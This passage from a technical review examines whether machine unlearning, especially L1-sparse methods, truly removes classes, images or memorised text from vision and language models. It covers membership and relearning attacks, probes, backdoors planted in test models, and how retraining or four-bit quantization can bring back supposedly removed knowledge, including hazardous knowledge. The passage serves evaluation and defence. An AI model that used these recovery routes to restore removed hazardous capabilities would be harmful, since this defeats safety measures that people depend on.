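|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | −0.1 | 51.2 | 51.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 4.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| L1-sparse unlearning | 5.1 | 53.1 | 57.6 |
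| SalUn | 2.3 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.6 | 61.8 | 72.9 |

Before relearning, the penalty seems to help a little, lowering attack accuracy from 56.1% to 53.1%. After relearning, the difference disappears. The initial three-point difference could easily be chance, since each figure appears, judging from the detection rates, to be based on about 500 forgotten images and as many unseen ones. If the difference is real, the penalty may have only hidden traces of the forgotten images from the outputs. On CIFAR-10, the attack is barely better than guessing, with an accuracy of 50.4% for plain fine-tuning, 51.2% for l1-sparse unlearning and 50.3% for retraining. In the ablation, removing the penalty from the two-phase method also makes little difference for individual images.

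Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining traces to incomplete training. An unlearned network can have the right accuracy on the forget set because it has become less accurate overall, in which case further training on the retain set also restores its accuracy on the forgotten images. On CIFAR20, the l1-sparse network classified 90.5% of the retain set correctly, compared with 94.3% after plain fine-tuning and almost 100% after retraining. Jia and colleagues' random-forgetting results had the same problem.

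The single-weight calculation suggests why classes and individual images differ, though no experiment here has confirmed this explanation. Removing a whole class leaves some weights that the retain set hardly needs, and the penalty can drive those to zero. For a single photograph of a ship, the network mostly uses weights that it also needs for other ships, and the penalty barely moves them. The photograph's trace is then a slight shift in useful weights, and the penalty cannot remove that shift selectively.

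On this account, the penalty should have a larger effect on unusual images, which a network has to memorise separately. The RULI results partly fit this, since the l1-sparse network forgot many of the memorised images in the retain set. Each of those images still contributed to the loss, but one image among tens of thousands contributes very little, and the penalty may outweigh it. If so, l1-sparse unlearning removes individual memorised images whether or not anyone asked for their deletion. Random forget sets contain few unusual images, so an average over them would not show the effect. Comparing plain fine-tuning with l1-sparse unlearning on strongly memorised images in the forget set would test this directly.

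### Relearning a class that the network never saw

A relearning test can also give a false alarm, because a network may learn a new class quickly from general abilities. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) shows how large this effect can be, using a test that retrains the network without images. The test generates random vectors of the kind that the last layer takes as input. Vectors that the layer classifies confidently keep the class it gave them, while uncertain ones get the label of the removed class. The test then retrains only the last layer on these vectors and measures accuracy on real images.

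The idea is that uncertain vectors lie near the boundaries between classes. If the earlier layers still separate the removed class from the others, moving those boundaries slightly may be enough for the network to recognise it again.

Dehghani and colleagues also ran an older attack that uses five real images of the removed class to rebuild that class's weights in the last layer. The table gives ResNet-18's average accuracy on the removed class after each kind of relearning. Before relearning, accuracy was at or near zero in every case except SalUn on CIFAR-10, where it was 8.4%.

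| Dataset | Relearning data | Retrained | Plain fine-tuning | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No images | 32.7 | 32.0 | 80.9 |
| | Five images | 10.5 | 4.8 | 44.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | No images | 46.7 | 33.5 | 35.7 |
| | Five images | 39.6 | 26.3 | 41.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | No images | 39.4 | 37.8 | 22.8 |
| | Five images | 4.2 | 47.6 | 57.8 |

A retrained model that had never seen the class still recognised 33% to 47% of its images after relearning without images, so a recovery of that size in an unlearned network is not evidence that the network kept the class. On CIFAR-10, SalUn recovered to 80.9%, far above the retrained model. This agrees with the Reminiscence Attack. Plain fine-tuning looks no worse than retraining in most rows, although it was sometimes easier to reverse for individual classes.

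The Reminiscence Attack, by contrast, detected most classes removed by plain fine-tuning. It retrains the whole network on real images and measures how fast the class is relearned, while these two attacks change only the last layer and measure the accuracy reached. Both findings could hold if traces in earlier layers speed up relearning without making the class easy to recover from the last layer alone. The choice of test also mattered on Tiny ImageNet. With five real images, accuracy on the class reached 47.6% after plain fine-tuning and 4.2% after retraining, but with no images the two were almost equal.

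Dehghani and colleagues compare ten methods, but l1-sparse unlearning is not one of them, so the evidence that a weight penalty makes a removed class harder to relearn still comes mainly from the Reminiscence Attack.

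## What remains readable inside the network

Relearning tests indirectly measure what a network still holds, by how easily it relearns a removed class. Researchers can also check directly whether the network's activations still distinguish that class. Most studies that do this leave out L1 methods. In one that includes l1-sparse unlearning, the penalised network came closer to a retrained model than most others did, but plain fine-tuning with a larger step size probably came closer still.

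### Changing only the final layer

Editing only the final layer can reduce a classifier's accuracy on ships to zero, even if the earlier layers still detect hulls and masts.

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, deliberately built a network that forgets a class only in its last layer. They froze every other layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and trained the last one to copy the original network's outputs, but with the score for one class set to minus infinity. The edit took 6.2 seconds and gave a forget error of 100%. Its membership score was closer to the retrained model's than those of plain fine-tuning, random labelling, gradient ascent, l1-sparse unlearning and SalUn, and its output probabilities were the second closest. On these measures it was among the best methods, although it changed nothing before the final layer.

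They then replaced the final layer of several unlearned networks with a randomly initialised one and trained only that layer on 2% of the training data, or about 100 images per class. The new layer recognised more than 82% of test images of the forgotten class when it was trained on top of the earlier layers left by SalUn or random labelling, compared with at most 41% on top of a retrained model's earlier layers.

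*An Illusion of Unlearning?* applied existing methods to only the final layer. Plain fine-tuning of that layer reduced accuracy on a removed CIFAR-10 class to 0%, compared with 47.7% when all the weights could change. Random labelling, SalUn and SCRUB also reached 0% on the final layer, and all four methods kept at least 93% accuracy on the other classes.

The paper explains this through neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. Each class's activations cluster around their average, and the final-layer weights for that class point in the same direction as the average. This alignment gives the class's images a high score. The paper proves that if the activations stay fixed, gradient ascent turns the removed class's weights to point directly away from its average. The class's images then get a very low score for their own class, but their activations still form a tight cluster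 that a new final layer can identify. In the experiments, the removed class's weights moved out of alignment with its average, while those of the other classes stayed mostly aligned.

*Erased, but Not Gone* proves that a network can produce the same outputs as a retrained model and still contain readable information about what was removed. The final layer of ResNet-18 turns 512 activations into ten scores, so the activations can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any score. A network could shift its activations for every ship along one of these directions and still give exactly the retrained model's scores, while a probe that reads that direction could find the ships.

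### Measuring information layer by layer

Jeon and colleagues measure how much the activations at each layer reveal about whether an image belongs to the forget set. Let $Z_\ell$ be the activations at layer $\ell$, and let $Y$ be 1 for images in the forget set and 0 for the rest. The mutual information is

$$I(Z_\ell;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid Z_\ell),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before seeing the activations and $H(Y\mid Z_\ell)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a tenth of the images belong to the forget set, $H(Y)$ is 0.47 bits. Activations that identify the forget set perfectly carry all 0.47 bits, and activations that say nothing about it carry none.

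No formula gives this quantity for a real network, so they estimate it by training. They freeze the network up to layer $\ell$ and replace the layers above with fresh copies that have random weights. These copies, $f$, turn the activations into a vector, and a second function, $g$, assigns one vector to each value of $Y$. Training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp\big(f(z_k)\cdot g(y_k)\big)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big(f(z_k)\cdot g(y_j)\big)}$$

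over batches of $K$ images. The fraction is large when an image's activations match its own label better than they match the labels in the batch on average.

Suppose a tenth of a batch belongs to the forget set and $f$ and $g$ match every image perfectly. The fraction is then 10 for each forget image and 1/0.9 for each of the others. The average of their base-2 logarithms is $0.1\times 3.32 + 0.9\times 0.15 \approx 0.47$, which equals the full uncertainty about whether an image belongs to the forget set. If the activations contain no information about this, the best possible fraction is 1, and its logarithm is 0. In practice the result is a lower bound on the information in the activations, because a better $f$ might extract more. Since $f$ has several layers, it can pick up information that a linear probe would miss.

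The original and retrained models give nearly the same values in their early layers. This is unsurprising, because the picture itself shows whether it contains a ship, and early layers pass most of the picture on. The models differ in the later layers, so Jeon and colleagues add up the information over the last two blocks of ResNet-18, or the last three of the larger ResNet-50. With $I^{u}$, $I^{r}$ and $I^{o}$ for the unlearned, retrained and original models, their Information Difference Index is

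$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \left(I^{u}_\ell - I^{r}_\ell\right)}{\sum_\ell \left(I^{o}_\ell - I^{r}_\ell\right)}.$$

If the totals are 0.6 bits for the fine-tuned model, 0.5 for the retrained model and 0.8 for the original, the index is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. An index of 0 matches the retrained model, 1 matches the original, and a negative value means that less can be read from the activations than from those of the retrained model. The network with only its final layer altered scores exactly 1.

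### How l1-sparse unlearning scored

The table gives the index after removing one class, or five classes for ImageNet. In these tests, gradient ascent also trains on the retain set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.832 | 0.529 | 0.343 |
| Random labelling | 0.830 | 0.804 | 0.467 | 1.002 |
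| Plain fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.607 | 0.610 | 0.102 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.392 | 0.328 |
| L1-sparse unlearning | 0.293 | 0.184 | 0.334 | 0.239 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.067 | 0.339 | 0.517 |

On CIFAR-10, SalUn and random labelling left the later layers close to those of the original model. Jeon and colleagues say that SCRUB and l1-sparse unlearning approximate the retrained model. This is accurate for SCRUB, but on ResNet-18, l1-sparse unlearning kept 29% of the excess information, only slightly less than gradient ascent did. L1-sparse unlearning gave more consistent results than SCRUB across these four tests. On ImageNet, plain fine-tuning came closer to the retrained model than either method.

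Besides the penalty, the two fine-tuning methods differed in training length and step size. On the CIFAR networks, plain fine-tuning ran for 25 epochs with a step size of 0.00001, and l1-sparse unlearning ran for ten with a step size of 0.0002. Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned a network without the penalty at five times the usual step size, to see whether it could replace the retrained model as the reference. They don't list its index, but it can be calculated from their other figures. If this network has index $s$, using it as the reference changes any other index $x$ to $(x-s)/(1-s)$. The index of l1-sparse unlearning on CIFAR-10 changed from 0.293 to 0.273, so $s$ is about 0.03. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives an $s$ of 0.25, compared with an index of 0.334 for l1-sparse unlearning.

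Plain fine-tuning with a larger step size therefore removed more of this information than the L1 penalty did on both datasets. It probably also lowered test accuracy, though Jeon and colleagues do not report by how much. The table's comparison is still a poor measure of what the penalty adds, because the results depend so much on the step size.

A low index can also come from general damage. A network with random weights scores −1.28 on CIFAR-10 and −2.96 on CIFAR-100, so Jeon and colleagues advise against using the index alone. On CIFAR-100, l1-sparse unlearning had a test accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 77.5% for plain fine-tuning and 79.5% for retraining, so damage may explain part of its lower index.

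The method did worse when it had more classes to remove. With two CIFAR-10 classes its index rose to 0.560. With 20 CIFAR-100 classes it was 1.035, no better than the original, and the network still classified 16.5% of the forget set correctly. SCRUB scored 0.997 in the same test. (With five CIFAR-100 classes, however, l1-sparse unlearning scored 0.196.)

For random forgetting, whether an image belongs to the forget set has little to do with its content, so Jeon and colleagues measure how much the activations reveal about the correct class of each forgotten image. On CIFAR-10, l1-sparse unlearning scored −0.157 and plain fine-tuning −0.069, where a negative score means that the activations reveal less than those of the retrained model. Their test accuracies were 91.3% and 92.9%, against 95.3% for retraining. The negative scores are therefore more likely to reflect the general loss of accuracy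 seen in other tests of random forgetting than unusually thorough erasure.

### Two probe studies that seem to disagree

*Erased, but Not Gone* and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* both train linear probes on the activations just before the final layer, using images of all the classes. Neither study tests an L1 method.

*Erased, but Not Gone* covers five methods designed around the network's outputs (SCRUB, Boundary Shrink, UNSIR, Amnesiac Unlearning and SSD) and two versions of POUR, which alters the activations directly. UNSIR disrupts a class with artificial noise and then repairs the network. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* also covers SCRUB and UNSIR, along with plain fine-tuning, gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, random labelling, SalUn and a method that uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to suppress the directions that distinguish the removed class.

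Both studies removed one class at a time from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of removed-class images that the probe recognised. The first column of figures comes from *Erased, but Not Gone*, which removed airplanes. The second comes from *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, which removed each of the ten classes in turn and averaged the results.

| Network | Airplanes | Average of ten classes |
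|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2 | 94.0 |
| Retrained | 45.1 | 77.4 |
| SCRUB | 46.0 | 74.8 |
| UNSIR | 54.2 | 85.3 |
| Boundary Shrink | 49.4 | |
| SSD | 70.2 | |
| POUR, version D | 70.2 | |
| Amnesiac Unlearning | 74.7 | |
| POUR, version P | 83.4 | |
| SVD | | 61.8 |
| Gradient ascent | | 67.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | | 89.7 |
| Random labelling | | 92.5 |
| SalUn | | 92.6 |

The studies disagree about whether the removed class remains linearly separable in a retrained model. *Erased, but Not Gone* concludes from its 45.1% result that it does not, while *An Illusion of Unlearning?* concludes from its 77.4% result that it does. *An Illusion* attributes this to transferability, meaning that features a network learns from some classes also help it recognise others. A network trained on birds and trucks, for instance, has learned about wings and metal surfaces.

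The dataset and architecture are the same, so they cannot explain the 32-point gap. The choice of class is also unlikely to explain it. The standard deviation across the ten classes in the second study was only 4.6 points, so airplanes would have to be an extreme exception.

Two other differences should have pushed the results the other way. *Erased, but Not Gone* scores the probe on the forget set, which the probe was trained on, while *An Illusion of Unlearning?* uses test images, which are normally harder. *Erased, but Not Gone* also starts its CIFAR-10 networks from weights trained on CIFAR-100, which should have given them more general features.

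The probe's training is a more likely cause. *Erased, but Not Gone* trained its probe for ten epochs with a step size of 0.001. That may be enough to find a class that already forms a tight cluster, as in the original network, but not one that is scattered among others. The accuracy on the retained classes fits this explanation. In that study, adding the probe to the retrained model lowered this accuracy from 98.7% to 98.3%. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, it fell from 94.7% to 90.5%, so that probe became less accurate on the old classes as it learned to recognise the new one. Neither study varied the probe's training alone, so this remains an inference.

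*An Illusion of Unlearning?* also uses a simpler readout that needs no training and assigns each image to the class whose average activations are nearest. On the same retrained networks, it correctly classified only 47.1% of images from the removed class, compared with 77.4% for the linear probe, so how well a network appears to separate a class can depend heavily on the test. Both figures are far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

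### The retrained model as a control

A probe, like a relearning test, can succeed on a network that never saw the removed class. A good result is evidence that an unlearned network kept something from its original training only if it exceeds the result for a model retrained without that class. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define the forgetting gap as the probe's accuracy on the unlearned model minus its accuracy on the retrained one.

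Compared with the retrained model, the two probe studies largely agree on the methods they share. SCRUB is 0.9 points above the retrained model in one study and 2.6 points below it in the other, and UNSIR is 9.0 and 7.9 points above it. The agreement on UNSIR may be a coincidence, because in *Erased, but Not Gone* that method reduced accuracy on the retained classes to 27.6%. A raw probe accuracy of 75% is strong evidence of retention for Amnesiac Unlearning in *Erased, but Not Gone*, where it is about 30 points above the retrained model, but not for SCRUB in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, where it is slightly below.

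Using the control also makes the probe results agree with the information measure. The next table rescales the probe accuracies from *An Illusion of Unlearning?* so that the retrained model is 0 and the original is 1, as in the index. Both columns are for one CIFAR-10 class and ResNet-18.

| Method | Information index | Rescaled probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Random labelling | 0.83 | 0.91 |
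| Plain fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| SCRUB | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.33 | −0.62 |

Different teams trained the networks and used different measures, but their results are similar except those for gradient ascent. SalUn and random labelling therefore probably leave most of a removed CIFAR-10 class readable in ResNet-18.

On CIFAR-100, none of the methods in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* left more information about the removed class than retraining did, by the probe's measure. After one class was removed, the probe recognised 67% to 79% of its images in the unlearned networks, compared with 85.2% in the retrained model. The figure for the original network was 75.0%, so without the retrained model as a control, the unlearned networks would seem to have kept almost all the information about the class.

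This result does not prove erasure either. The original network certainly holds the class, but it also scored below the retrained model, possibly because the retrained model already fits the 99 retained classes closely, so the probe's training concentrates on the new one. The figures are also noisy, with standard deviations of 6 to 16 points for most networks across the five classes tested. Because the test cannot distinguish the original from the retrained model, it cannot show whether the networks in between still hold the class.

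Removing more classes makes the comparison more informative. With 20 Tiny ImageNet classes removed from ResNet-50, the probe recognised 30.4% of their images in the retrained model, 66.1% in the original and 55% to 64% in the unlearned networks. The retrained model probably had fewer features useful for recognising the missing classes, because many related classes were missing too.

Yu and colleagues found forgetting gaps of up to 15.4 points in networks that several parties train jointly, with each party holding part of every image. Their methods did not include an L1 penalty either. For individual images removed at random, their probe did no better than chance. A linear probe relies on a direction that separates the forget set from the rest, and a random set of photographs has no common content to provide one. Such images can still leave a trace, since membership attacks can often detect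 them.

Matching the control on a probe is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Erased, but Not Gone* compared whole patterns of activations using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether images that have similar activations in one network also have similar activations in another. A score of 1 means that the patterns match apart from rotation and scale. Pairs of retrained models scored 0.78 to 0.84 on the airplanes. SCRUB, which came within a point of retraining on the probe, scored 0.52 against the retrained models, lower than the original network's 0.58. All seven methods fell outside the range for retrained pairs. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the class survived, though, because any distortion lowers it, and the badly damaged UNSIR network scored 0.02.

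The retrained model fails as a control if it was already trained on the removed class. Jeon and colleagues started their vision transformers from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, a very large and varied photo collection, and repeated only the later training stage without the forget set. Both the original and the retrained transformer may therefore have learned about the removed class during pretraining. If they differ little, the index divides by a small number and becomes unstable. In these transformers, l1-sparse unlearning scored −0.573 on CIFAR-10, 1.144 on CIFAR-100 and 0.831 on ImageNet, so its fairly low scores on ResNets may not carry over to pretrained networks.

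## Evidence from language models

There is very little direct evidence on whether an L1 penalty can erase anything from a language model. The group-penalty experiment on Llama did not test for unwanted skills, and the GPT-2 model with closed gates could still predict toxic text. The closest to a direct test uses memorised texts and altered prompts. Other studies retrain or compress language models edited without an L1 penalty and find that knowledge often survives an edit that seemed to remove it.

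### Memorised text under altered prompts

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tried to make the small language model GPT-Neo 125M forget texts it had memorised. Given the first 50 tokens (words or word fragments) of such a text, the model reproduced the next 50. The researchers compared gradient ascent with two sparse edits. Sparse fine-tuning changed only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, using a fixed mask and no L1 penalty. Neuron pruning used gates trained with an L1 penalty to choose 0.1% of the neurons and switched them off.

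They then altered the prompts for each text in roughly a thousand ways. They cut the beginning of some prompts, extended some by up to 20 tokens of the text, and replaced words in others with similar ones. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of the longest passage the edited model reproduced exactly.

| Edit | Original prompt | Longer or shorter prompts | Prompts with similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
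| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning with an L1 penalty | 4 | 14 | 11 |

After gradient ascent or sparse fine-tuning, the model recited 22% of the texts in full with the original prompts and 56% with the altered ones. Pruning was more robust, but it did not fully prevent recitation. The pruned model no longer continued a Shakespeare sonnet from its usual prompt, but it recited the last lines word for word when given a longer prompt.

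Some of the increase is an artefact, because the altered prompts give the model a thousand chances to produce the text instead of one. A model can also predict parts of a text it never memorised. In a related experiment on another small model, a copy that had never been trained on the texts still predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly. But neither effect can explain why, after gradient ascent, a model reproduced 50 tokens of computer code full of random digits. The shorter passages recovered after pruning are weaker evidence that the texts survived.

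Pruning also damaged the model more broadly. Accuracy fell by 25 percentage points on the 90 target texts and by 9 on other memorised texts. The pruned model often repeated itself when given altered prompts, and a stronger L1 penalty made its output degenerate further.

Huang and colleagues think memorised text is hard to remove because the model reconstructs it partly from its general knowledge of language. They trained two copies of a model from the same starting point, showed the texts to only one, and transferred activations from that copy to the other. Some transfers made the second copy produce the next memorised token. In most layers, more than half of these transfers still worked when the second copy used its own weights for that layer, although it had never seen the text. A weight penalty would probably spare the weights used for both recitation and ordinary language, but Huang and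 colleagues did not test one.

### Learned masks against planted text

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models*, compared 17 methods on small models in which they had planted two kinds of unwanted text: "noise", which was slightly altered copies of ordinary sequences, and a backdoor that made the model repeat one token after a trigger. They also tested eight of the methods on Pythia, a family of larger models, using texts the models had memorised in their original training.

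Two of the methods were Slimming and Hard Concrete, the gate methods that Chang and colleagues used to find memorised text. The best of the new methods, BalancedSubnet, learns a mask over individual weights to find a small set that the model needs to produce the memorised text, while avoiding those it needs for other text. It then deletes that set.

The table shows the percentage of unwanted texts that each model still reproduced, followed by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text. Lower values are better for both.

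| Method | Small model, noise | Small model, backdoor | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 13.1 / 56.9 | 100 / 63.2 | 89.3 / 19.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0 / 51.7 | 0 / 57.6 | not tested |
| Slimming (L1) | 0 / 62.1 | 100 / 63.0 | 58.0 / 20.1 |
| Hard Concrete | 0 / 69.9 | 100 / 63.0 | 13.7 / 27.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0 / 57.2 | 0 / 71.9 | 6.5 / 22.7 |

Slimming, the only L1 method in the table, left more than half of the memorised texts in Pythia. Its backdoor result is doubtful because its row is identical to another method's, down to the hundredth of a second in running time, which looks like a copying error. However, Hard Concrete failed on the same backdoor, so it would not be surprising if Slimming did too.

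Protecting other text seems to matter more than sparsity. A version of BalancedSubnet without this protection removed slightly more of the texts from Pythia, leaving 3.2%, but raised the perplexity to 29.4.

Plain fine-tuning did best on the small language model. Five epochs on the clean data removed both kinds of planted text and improved general performance. Fine-tuning took about an hour, compared with 93 seconds for BalancedSubnet on the noise. Adding a weight penalty could not have improved the forgetting score, which had already reached zero, but might have brought it there sooner.

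Under all these scores, a text counts as forgotten once the model stops continuing it from its original opening. Huang and colleagues used altered prompts to show how much memorized text this criterion can miss.

### Relearning after neuron pruning

Even deleting half of a model's neurons may remove an ability only temporarily. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small language models to pick out names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names, deleted the top half without using an L1 penalty, and retrained the models on the same task.

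Pruning DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, lowered its score for finding names from 0.937 to 0.034, where 1 is perfect. Two epochs of retraining raised it to 0.915. The neurons that responded most to place names were in the last layer before pruning, but were more common in the middle layers after retraining. Many of the neurons that took over had already responded to related words. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese".

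This shows that other neurons can take over a deleted function, but not that the model still had the ability after pruning. The retraining data taught the task directly, and the original fine-tuning had lasted only three epochs, so recovering in two epochs is not clearly faster than learning the task anew. Lo and colleagues report no comparison with a pruned model that had never learned to find names.

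The method also did not always find the most important neurons. In DistilGPT2, deleting the selected half lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

### Retraining on other facts

A relearning test is more informative if the model cannot learn the tested information from the retraining data. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Because the facts are unrelated, learning when a king took the throne does not help the model answer when a video game came out. If accuracy on the remaining fifth rises, the model must have retained those facts after unlearning.

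They tried gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, training on wrong answers, and RMU, a method that disrupts the model's activations on the unwanted text. None of these uses an L1 penalty or a sparse mask. The recovery rate is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

measured on the untouched facts. For knowledge from the original training, including the dates of historical events and hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. On the historical dates, RMU could be strong enough to cut accuracy on the retain set to 25%, and retraining still brought the dates back.

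The recovery rate somewhat overstates the attacker's success, because the questions had four possible answers and guessing gives 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which still recovers about four fifths of the original model's lead over guessing.

The exception was a set of randomly generated birth years for invented people, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. In an early version, some names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining seemed to recover the information. After Deeb and Roger corrected the mistake, the recovery rate fell below 35% when the information had been removed by gradient ascent or by training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. A model that had never learned the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so if the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery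 rate below 35% is barely better than guessing.

A failed attack could also mean that the attack was too weak to recover hidden birthdays. Deeb and Roger checked this by hiding some on purpose. They taught the model birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the upper half, so the information had to remain in the lower half. Accuracy fell to 35% after unlearning and rose to 83% after retraining on other birthdays. Since the attack can recover hidden birthdays, its failure in the corrected experiment is good evidence that two of the methods erased the birthdays there.

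Invented facts are convenient for testing L1 methods, because a researcher who fine-tunes a model on them knows exactly what it learned and can easily train a copy without them. But a method that removes these facts may still fail on knowledge from the original training. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Invented birthdays may also be easier to remove because they are arbitrary and unconnected to anything else the model knows. One dataset cannot separate these explanations, but mixing invented birthdays into a model's original training data would help to do so.

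### Selecting updates by their side effects

An edit can be selective without being sparse. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a 2025 progress report, draws on hundreds of small experiments with language models. Nearly every method made the model perform badly on the forget set, but fine-tuning then usually restored its accuracy almost at once. The report attributes much of this to updates that break general abilities instead of the target. Training a model not to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France also suppressed the answer "Rome" for the capital of Italy about 75% as much, apparently because the model had unlearned something about the word "capital".

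The proposed remedy, called disruption masking, compares two gradients at each weight. If $u_i$ is the gradient of the unlearning loss and $r_i$ is the gradient of the retain loss, the update is

$$\Delta w_i = \begin{cases} -\eta\,u_i & \text{if } u_i \text{ and } r_i \text{ have the same sign,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the unlearning gradients of two weights are 0.5 and 0.3, and their retain gradients are 0.2 and −0.4. Only the first weight moves, because its two gradients have the same sign, while changing the second would harm the retained abilities. If the signs of the unlearning and retain gradients were unrelated, about half the weights could move at each step, so the edit would not be sparse. An L1 change penalty blocks updates to weights with small gradients, whether or not those updates would do any harm.

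The full method, MUDMAN, also keeps a copy of the model that it repeatedly retrains on the unwanted ability. The unlearning gradients come from this copy, because an ability can no longer be located from the main model's gradients once it is hidden. According to the report, MUDMAN outperforms TAR, an earlier method that also uses retraining, by 40%. The report does not show how accuracy changed during relearning, and one reader objected that longer retraining might have eliminated the difference.

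In the discussion below the report, its author describes a newer version that cut accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 40% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. General performance barely changed. The author says the drop persisted after fine-tuning on other facts, but does not show those results. A model trained to be less prone to making threats regained that tendency under a fine-tuning attack.

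Two of the unsuccessful methods resemble L1 edits. One allowed only updates that shrank the weights, and the other changed only a small percentage of weights, chosen because they mattered most for the unwanted task and least for others. Deleting individual weights worked much better than deleting neurons, but neither was robust. The report gives no figures for these experiments, and none used an L1 penalty, so they are only weak evidence against relying on sparsity.

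### Recovery through four-bit rounding

Companies often round a language model's weights to save memory, a step called quantization. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can undo unlearning. With unlearning methods that also protected general performance, models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83% after rounding to four bits. Rounding to eight bits made little difference.

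The table shows how closely several models could reproduce passages from the *Harry Potter* books, on a scale from 0 to 100. NPO is a milder variant of gradient ascent.

| Model | Before rounding | After rounding to four bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 66.0 |

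This is unusually clear evidence of suppression. Rounding supplies no text from the books, so it cannot teach the model anything about them, and it did not improve the retrained model. The passages that came back when the NPO model was rounded must still have been in its weights.

Four-bit rounding moves each weight to the nearest multiple of a step,

$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{4-1}},$$

where the maximum is over a group of weights. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning changes the weights too little to survive this, so the rounded model is nearly the same as the rounded original. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation.

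Newer methods are less fragile. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), four-bit rounding raised one measure of remembered text by 4.7 points for the paper's method and by 29.6 points for the older SimNPO. *KUDA* (2026), whose method alters the model's internal representations, reports no consistent recovery.

### Few large changes or many small ones

If rounding erases small weight changes, an edit that makes a few large changes should survive better than one that makes many small ones, which would favour an L1 penalty on the changes. But this argument is incomplete, because a change smaller than the rounding step can also survive. With a step of 25, a weight that moves from 12.4 to 12.6 rounds to 25 instead of 0.

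Suppose the rounding step is 1 and an edit raises 10,000 weights by 0.01 each, for a total of 100. If the original values lie at random positions between the rounding boundaries, about 100 weights will cross a boundary and rise by a full step. The total change after rounding is therefore still about 100, with a typical random error of 10. An edit that raises 100 weights by 1 each also adds up to 100, with no random error. Large changes therefore survive rounding more reliably, but the total of many small changes normally survives too.

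*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) makes this argument in general form and traces much of the recovery to a fault in the training software. The program that Zhang and colleagues used stores weights in bfloat16 and rounds each update to the nearest available value. As in reinforcement learning, most updates are then too small to change a weight unless it is close to zero. Four-bit rounding sets many of those near-zero weights to zero both before and after unlearning, which erases the edit.

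They repeated the unlearning on Llama 2 7B, with news articles as the forget set, and tried two other ways of storing the updates. One rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. The other uses float32. The table uses a similar measure of remembered text and covers runs that they stopped before the model had forgotten too much.

| How training stores the weights | Weights changed | Before four-bit rounding | After four-bit rounding |
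|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16, nearest value | 16.6% | 9.1 | 34.0 |
| bfloat16, random rounding | 76.8% | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| float32 | 70.6% | 12.7 | 14.8 |

The sparsest edit was the only fragile one. It was also the smallest by root-mean-square change, but the float32 edit was only about 25% larger, so size is unlikely to explain the whole difference in fragility.

In a further experiment, Yuan and Yuan trained a model with about a billion weights in float32 and let only 9.34% of them change. When those weights were originally close to zero, four-bit rounding raised the model's score on the forgotten material by 26.2 points. The score fell by 0.9 points when the weights were chosen at random and by 1.5 points when they were large. All three edits were equally sparse, so the difference came from the original size of the changed weights.

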